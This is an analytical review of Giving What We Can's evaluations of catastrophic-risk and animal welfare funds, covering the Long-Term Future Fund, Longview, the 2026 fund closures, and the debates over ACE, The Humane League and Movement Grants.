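For catastrophic risks, GWWC had no established evaluator like GiveWell to compare the candidates with. The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017, made many small grants, often to individuals and new projects. Most of its recent grants were for AI safety, which includes research and policy work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Longview's Longtermism Fund also supported AI safety, as well as work on risks from engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It made fewer, larger grants, generally to bigger organisations. Longview renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund at the end of November 2023.

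GWWC recommended both. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. But the fund was slow to answer applicants and recorded too little of its reasoning. Applications had grown faster than its capacity to handle them.

Longview's process was stronger. In one case Townsend examined, Longview had consulted two highly qualified outside advisers and the previous funder about a technical project, and had made later payments depend on the first year's results. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but he lacked experience in the technical area and had to take most of the key premises on trust.

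Longview's investigations also varied in quality. In at least one, Longview gave very little attention to how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when considering whether to renew a grant. Townsend saw just one case in which Longview had investigated a project thoroughly and then turned it down, so he had little evidence of how it rejected weaker projects.

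Townsend didn't think Longview's better process meant its grants did more good. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would have paid for, which could make up for its weaker process. GWWC couldn't justify preferring either fund, so it gave each half of its Risks and Resilience Fund. Both funds could already spend millions of dollars a year, so Townsend didn't expect GWWC's contributions to use up their best opportunities soon.

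One of GWWC's main reasons for recommending each fund was that it knew of no clearly better alternative. This is weak support when there are few alternatives and the team hasn't examined them all. GWWC had not assessed Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund, and most of the other funders Townsend listed didn't take donations from the public.

In 2024 Huw, the Forum commenter who had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund was comparable to GiveWell, contrasted these verdicts with the one on Founders Pledge's health fund. GWWC had rejected that fund because of specific faults in its calculations, yet recommended two catastrophic-risk funds while admitting to conflicts of interest, limited information and a lack of expertise. Huw suggested that GWWC could mark the riskier or less thoroughly evaluated options on its website. Townsend replied that such warnings might make the funds look worse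 than they were.

That risk is real, but GWWC could label the evidence for a fund without discouraging anyone from giving. For instance, it could state that it had checked the fund's process but could not estimate its cost-effectiveness. Donors worried about AI could still choose the fund, and they would know what the recommendation meant.

### Both funds close

After the 2025 round, GWWC planned to re-evaluate both funds as one of its next priorities, but they closed before it could renew its 2023 verdicts.

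The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to step back in August 2026. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, many other funders now support AI safety, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. The manager who wrote the announcement also found that some of the most exciting grants created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, and chose a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who were leaving.

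Longview Philanthropy gave a simpler reason in *Emerging Challenges Fund*: a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since 2022. Longview suggested that its donors might turn to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth. Until then, that fund had depended on Longview for half of its grants.

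Giving What We Can (GWWC) wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that GWWC approached eight potential evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which supports work to reduce the risk of nuclear war, was available and ready. GWWC aimed to have the results by December 2026. It plans a larger round in early 2027, in which the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part.

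Meanwhile, what happens to a donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund depends on when GWWC receives it.

| Donation received | What GWWC plans to do with it |
|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | Give it to the two closing funds, which are each making a final round of grants |
| From October 2026, if the nuclear fund passes | Probably give the nuclear fund a share and hold the rest until the early 2027 evaluations are complete |
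| From October 2026, if the nuclear fund does not pass | Hold all of it until the early 2027 evaluations are complete |

GWWC expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter of 2027. Even if the nuclear fund passes, GWWC won't give it everything, because donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund have varied views about which risks matter most. It would rather wait than make a less informed choice now. Donors who don't want to wait can give directly to the nuclear fund, the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund, but GWWC doesn't currently recommend any of these.

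The Long-Term Future Fund is giving about a quarter of its remaining balance, or $0.9 million, to start the Transformative AI Fund. If it divides GWWC's last contributions in the same way, some of that money will go to a fund that GWWC has not yet assessed. GWWC counts the transfer as a good sign for the new fund, since the old managers could have spent the money themselves. However, the sign is not fully independent, because EA Funds runs both funds and one of the old managers plans to advise the new one.

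### A small field

One practical reason GWWC studies evaluators instead of charities is that it expects an evaluator's approach to change more slowly than a charity's work. This has been true of GiveWell, which has dozens of researchers, but less so of funds that depend on a few people. GWWC doubted the future of Founders Pledge's health fund after one researcher left, and its 2023 verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund lost most of its value when that fund's managers left.

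There are also few replacements. Moore found that apart from Founders Pledge, no impact-focused evaluator covers AI risks or pandemics, although several grantmakers work on them. The shortage isn't due to a lack of money. By Moore's rough estimates, around $600 million of the roughly $2 billion that the field moved in 2025 (about 30%) went to reducing catastrophic risks. But around $500 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, and ordinary donors have far fewer sources of advice.

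The two evaluations that GWWC has arranged so far, one on nuclear weapons and one on AI, would fill only part of the gap. EA Funds has said that, for now, the Transformative AI Fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. A donor worried mainly about pandemics would therefore need GWWC to approve another evaluator, and GWWC had not yet confirmed any other candidates for 2027.

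GWWC accepts that it may not find a suitable evaluator. In that case, its research team expects to choose where the money goes, with advice from a range of experts, until it finds one. GWWC would then be doing something close to the charity research it gave up years ago, in a cause area where the team has said it lacks deep expertise.

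## How did evaluators and readers respond, and why was the animal welfare verdict disputed?

Readers on the EA Forum mostly welcomed the first results, which Giving What We Can posted in November 2023. One commenter, whom Hoeijmakers addressed as Peter, had expected "a rubber stamp on the EA ecosystem" that would be popular on social media and attract donations. After reading the verdicts, Peter admitted being wrong and praised the team for not softening its criticism. Toby, who chose the post for a more prominent place on the Forum, thought evaluators were often good at assessing their own work, but liked the idea that they might no longer have to.

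Jonas Lindeløv wrote that the Danish fundraiser Giv Effektivt hoped to expand from global health into several causes by summer 2024, and that GWWC's work would play an important role in its decisions. The comment described a plan, so it is better evidence of interest in the evaluations than of their effect.

Most of the disagreement was about animal welfare, where GWWC turned down the best-known evaluator and then recommended one of that evaluator's charities anyway.

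### The decisions of 2023

GWWC recommended EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund because it thought that the fund's recent marginal grants and its way of choosing them were good enough, that the fund could use much more money, and that there was no clearly better alternative. It also criticised some of the reasoning behind the grants, and thought the fund could do more for its grantees than give them money.

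GWWC assessed two programmes run by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) and decided to rely on neither. Movement Grants seemed slightly weaker than the Animal Welfare Fund, though GWWC might have recommended it if the Animal Welfare Fund had not existed. GWWC turned down ACE's list of eleven recommended charities because ACE had paid too little attention to marginal cost-effectiveness when choosing them.

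GWWC itself considered the gap small. It expected donors to gain much more by switching from a random animal charity to any charity on ACE's list than by then switching to GWWC's recommendations.

GWWC then made an exception to its rule of assessing only evaluators. It recommended The Humane League's corporate campaigns, which press companies to treat chickens better, and gave them half of its Effective Animal Advocacy Fund. The Animal Welfare Fund received the other half. A passage from the ACE report, which Vasco Grilo quoted in the Giving What We Can question-and-answer session, lists four pieces of evidence for the exception:

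- ACE's own recommendation of The Humane League
- a 2018 evaluation by Founders Pledge of the charity's campaigns
- a 2019 review of such campaigns in general by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation
- a referral from the farm animal team at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which said the charity could use more money without a steep fall in results

GWWC had not assessed Founders Pledge, Rethink Priorities or Open Philanthropy, and it had just declined to rely on ACE. Four imperfect sources can still make a reasonable case when they agree, but two of these were more than four years old and covered campaigns from 2016 and 2017, mostly in the United States and Europe. GWWC doubted that the results would apply in places such as Africa, and assumed that campaigners had won the easiest victories first. It therefore expected the current campaigns to do less good per dollar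 than the earlier ones, perhaps much less.

GWWC also had a conflict of interest, since it and EA Funds both belonged to Effective Ventures. Hoeijmakers told a commenter that the two projects had separate management and that GWWC was under no pressure to recommend EA Funds. He mentioned that GWWC didn't recommend two of EA Funds' other funds, but this is weak evidence of GWWC's independence, because it hadn't looked into them. GWWC's published criticisms of the Animal Welfare Fund are stronger evidence.

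### Why not give everything to the Animal Welfare Fund?

A commenter called James found it "very bizarre" to split the money. He argued that if GWWC trusted the fund's managers, it could give them all the money. The managers could then pass some on to The Humane League if they thought that was the best use of the next dollar, and otherwise choose something better.

Hoeijmakers replied that GWWC couldn't justify calling either option better than the other. Finding that the fund would spend extra money well did not commit GWWC to following the fund's managers in everything. He added that someone could make the opposite complaint, that GWWC should recommend only The Humane League, because there was independent evidence for its campaigns but not for many of the young projects the fund supports. Some donors don't want to rely on grantmakers' judgement, or on GWWC's judgement of those grantmakers.

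This is a good reason to recommend The Humane League alongside the Animal Welfare Fund, but a weaker reason to divide GWWC's own fund between them. A donor who distrusts grantmakers can give to the charity directly, while a donor to GWWC's fund has already chosen to let others decide. For that donor, the split makes sense only if the Animal Welfare Fund's managers would give The Humane League too little. GWWC had not argued that they would, so I think James's objection still holds for the split.

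James also thought GWWC was being inconsistent, since it had marked Movement Grants down for spreading its money across many groups. Hoeijmakers answered that GWWC had criticised Movement Grants because it seemed to give up expected impact to reach so many groups, not because of the number itself.

### Three charities out of eleven

GWWC asked for more information on only three of ACE's eleven recommended charities. James inferred this from the report and objected that the others, including the Good Food Institute and the Fish Welfare Initiative, never had a chance of being recommended. Hoeijmakers confirmed that GWWC had asked about only three. ACE had picked those for which it thought it could make the strongest case by GWWC's standards, and the case for The Humane League was the strongest. He explained that GWWC had no capacity to evaluate individual charities, so it could only choose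 between recommending the Animal Welfare Fund alone and adding the one charity for which enough evidence already existed.

James suspected that the team had favoured certainty over expected impact, which he called measurability bias. Hoeijmakers shared this worry. He said there was "some implicit measurability bias" in the recommendations, because GWWC had chosen The Humane League over ACE's other charities largely for the evidence that happened to be available. He considered this an acceptable downside, but denied that GWWC preferred certainty.

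An example with invented numbers shows the difference. For the same money, charity A will almost certainly free 100 hens from cages, and charity B has an even chance of freeing 400 or none. B would free 200 hens on average, so a donor who chooses A gives up expected impact for certainty. Hoeijmakers said GWWC would choose B. But suppose nobody has studied charity C, which might free 20 hens or 1,000. GWWC would pass over C because it would have no estimate it could defend.

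The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help charity C, and it limits what GWWC could claim for The Humane League. Hoeijmakers first called the campaigns, alongside the Animal Welfare Fund, GWWC's "best guess" for maximising expected impact. When James pressed him, he said only that the campaigns were the best recommendation GWWC could make with the information it had from evaluators. The evidence supports only the second claim, since GWWC had no basis for ranking The Humane League above eight charities it hadn't considered.

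### Specialists and large funders

James doubted that many experienced animal advocates would name The Humane League as one of the two best places to give the next dollar. He asked why donors should follow GWWC, which had not evaluated any charities itself, rather than specialists at ACE, Open Philanthropy or the Animal Welfare Fund.

Hoeijmakers replied that GWWC wasn't asking them to, because its recommendations rested on those same specialists and its job was to help donors use their advice. The specialists did supply the evidence and endorse The Humane League, but only GWWC singled it out. GWWC had asked Open Philanthropy whether the charity was a cost-effective option, not whether it was the best one, and ACE rejected any suggestion that The Humane League was better than ACE's other recommended charities.

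Grilo raised a different problem in February 2024. Open Philanthropy had granted The Humane League $8.3 million in 2023 and presumably wanted the charity to reach a certain level of funding. If other donors gave more, Open Philanthropy might give less and spend the difference elsewhere. By Grilo's count, about 10% of Open Philanthropy's grant money had gone to animal welfare. In the worst case, a $100 donation to The Humane League would free $100 of Open Philanthropy's money, of which only about $10 would go to animal welfare.

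Grilo later updated the comment after a response from Lewis Bollard, who directed Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme. Grilo now understood that donors need not worry much about displacing the programme's grants. Bollard was well placed to know, so this objection is largely resolved.

### What ACE accepted and what it disputed

ACE replied at length under Giving What We Can's posted results. It was disappointed but grateful for the detailed outside criticism, which it rarely receives. It agreed that it should make better use of what grantees told it, find ways to better account for how many animals a charity affects, and keep asking whether to make fewer, larger Movement Grants. It said that much of the criticism matched weaknesses it had already identified. The evaluation had come just as ACE was finishing its own charity recommendations, and ACE would have liked more time and the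 chance to make a case for more than three charities.

ACE thought GWWC underestimated how hard it is to predict the effect of an additional dollar. ACE had used rough calculations of this kind in earlier years and abandoned them. Because it reviews each charity only every two years and doesn't handle most of the donations it influences, it looks for charities that it trusts to use extra money well over a longer period without supervision.

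A commenter called Michael suggested that ACE was closer to such calculations than it seemed. ACE scored corporate campaigns from 1 to 7 on the number of animals they would affect. If one campaign would affect 10,000 hens and another 10 million, the second would affect a thousand times as many, but its score could be at most seven times as high. Michael proposed using the actual numbers and multiplying them by the improvement in each animal's welfare, the chance that companies would keep their promises, and the number of years before the change would have happened anyway. Max, from ACE, replied that the team had been thinking about ways to make its estimates easier to compare, including this one.

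The suggestion works best for campaigns with countable results. It is harder to apply to research or to building a movement in a country with few advocates, and ACE's other disagreements with GWWC were mostly about work like that. GWWC wanted Movement Grants to support only national or international projects. ACE expected to keep funding some regional projects because it received few good national applications in some places.

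ACE also defended supporting many approaches at once, since nobody knows which ways of helping animals work best. It argued that different approaches reinforce one another, and that concentrating on those with the clearest short-term results could leave important work underfunded because of measurability bias, which Hoeijmakers had acknowledged as a fault. This argument justifies some variety, but it doesn't establish how much ACE should give to each approach, which GWWC's questions about marginal cost-effectiveness were meant to settle.

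### Movement Grants passes in 2024

In 2023, Hoeijmakers told a reader that he personally leaned towards Movement Grants over a randomly chosen charity on ACE's list, though he couldn't justify this to the standard GWWC requires. A year later, GWWC recommended Movement Grants and gave it half of the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund.

ACE had removed two limits that GWWC disliked, one of $50,000 per application and one of $150,000 per organisation over its lifetime. Whitfield compared the programme's grants before and after the change with each other and with the Animal Welfare Fund's 2023 grants.

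| | Animal Welfare Fund, 2023 | Movement Grants, 2023 | Movement Grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 400 | About 200 | 324 |
| Applications funded | About 60 (15%) | About 50 (25%) | 31 (10%) |
| Funded in full, of those funded | About 30 (50%) | About 5 (10%) | 23 (74%) |
| Total granted | $4 million | $800,000 | $1.1 million |

The average Movement Grant therefore rose from about $16,000 to about $35,000. Whitfield thought this was probably an improvement, because the applicants differed so much in quality that it was better to pay for the best projects in full. Full funding also lets charities start sooner and spend less time looking for other donors. Seven grants were for exactly $50,000, so he checked whether ACE was still applying the old limit informally. Of the six he had information on, five had gone to applicants who asked for $50,000, and ACE had raised the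 sixth from a smaller amount, so ACE no longer seemed to be applying the limit.

GWWC had also thought ACE was too ready to fund a project simply because its region had few animal advocates. The share of money going to sub-Saharan Africa fell from 33% in 2023 to 8% in 2024. Whitfield treated this as fairly weak evidence, since the figure alone doesn't establish what the right share would be. He gave more weight to the individual grants. He read ACE's reasoning for projects in Thailand, Hungary and Ghana, and found that each had a clear plan and some potential to grow.

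The experts Whitfield consulted were less sure about the programme's grants to campaigns for more plant-based meals in places such as schools and universities, and generally had more confidence in campaigns to improve conditions for farmed animals. By his classification, the meal campaigns received about 11% of Movement Grants money, compared with 0.27% at the Animal Welfare Fund. Whitfield made rough estimates for some of the meal projects and found them competitive with at least some of the welfare projects that ACE funded. He decided that the evidence was too uncertain, and the share of grants too small, to reject the programme. As in 2023, GWWC consulted specialists but reached its own conclusion.

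Whitfield intended to reassess the Animal Welfare Fund in 2025 to update the other half of the comparison, but that year's round included no animal welfare evaluator. Giving What We Can instead listed the fund among its next priorities.

### ACE's charity list fails again

Giving What We Can again declined to rely on ACE's charity recommendations in 2024. It acknowledged that ACE had improved how it measured scale and cost-effectiveness, but wasn't convinced that these measures had enough influence on the final choices. When recommending charities, ACE still mainly assessed what they were already doing, whereas for Movement Grants it assessed the projects that the grants would fund.

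Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) agreed to put more work into estimating cost-effectiveness and to consider more systematically how charities set their own priorities. But it thought GWWC had judged its published reviews more than its internal decisions. It also argued that the difference between existing and future work seldom matters, because charities usually use extra money to expand what they already do.

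ACE also doubted that, by GWWC's standard, any evaluator recommending whole animal charities could compete with a fund that pays for specific projects. A charity can spend an unrestricted donation on anything, so an evaluator has to predict its choices, while a fund can examine a single project and pay only for that. GWWC had suggested that ACE recommend particular programmes and review charities every year. ACE had done annual reviews until 2021, but switched to every two years largely because charities found annual reviews too demanding.

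This is ACE's strongest objection. The Humane League recommendation is an example, since GWWC endorsed the charity's corporate campaigns and not the charity as a whole. GWWC may be right that donors get more from the next dollar when they know what it will buy. However, it hasn't accounted for what charities lose when they can't move money to where they need it most, and ACE has good reason to consider that loss.

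### The Humane League loses its place

GWWC also removed The Humane League from its recommendations in 2024, but stressed that it did not think less of the charity's work. It explained that the evidence was out of date and that reviewing a single charity fell outside the project's scope. With Movement Grants approved, GWWC also had less need for a second option.

The Animal Welfare Fund kept its place even though GWWC had also last assessed it in 2023. When Grilo questioned this, Whitfield replied that GWWC had examined how the fund chooses what to support next, but only the quality of The Humane League's current programmes. If circumstances changed, the fund's managers could choose different grants, whereas GWWC didn't know how The Humane League would use extra money.

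That distinction is fair, but GWWC could have drawn it a year earlier, because it had already described the 2018 and 2019 reports as possibly out of date when it made the exception. The main change since then was that GWWC had found another fund to recommend. So for about a year, half of the Effective Animal Advocacy Fund had gone to a charity that GWWC chose partly because it wanted an alternative to the Animal Welfare Fund. This supports James's complaint about the split, although it doesn't show that the money did less good.

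### Did the evaluations change what evaluators do?

Movement Grants offers the clearest evidence that GWWC's evaluations led to changes. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) wrote that it had made several adjustments "after reflecting on GWWC's 2023 evaluation", and Whitfield could see the results in the programme's grants. It is less clear how much would have changed anyway, because ACE had said in 2023 that it already knew about many of the problems. The programme's manager also told Whitfield that it may have put too much weight on places where the movement had less room to grow.

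Other evaluators have reported smaller effects. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge said the 2024 evaluation helped push his organisation towards better processes. The Happier Lives Institute promised several changes after its own evaluation, and GiveWell made progress on the weaknesses GWWC had named in 2023. It is unclear from these accounts how much the evaluators would have improved without GWWC.

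GWWC's influence can also do harm if its standards are wrong. Rosie Bettle, who had managed the Founders Pledge health fund before moving to GiveWell, worried in the comments on the 2024 results that demands for rigour would encourage grantmakers to make only large grants, since a small one can't justify weeks of analysis. ACE was unsure whether some of the changes GWWC wanted would be best for animals. An evaluator that makes those changes will look better in GWWC's next report even if its grants do no more good.

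GWWC's published summary of its own impact includes no figure for this influence. In *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Whitfield (2026) estimated that GWWC generated $16 million for highly effective charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. These estimates cover pledges and donations, and Whitfield noted that they don't capture all of GWWC's impact.

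If GWWC's criticism had made the $1.1 million of Movement Grants in 2024 do 20% more good, the gain that year would have been worth roughly $220,000. This is small compared with $16 million, but the same percentage improvement at GiveWell, which directs far more money, would be worth many times as much.
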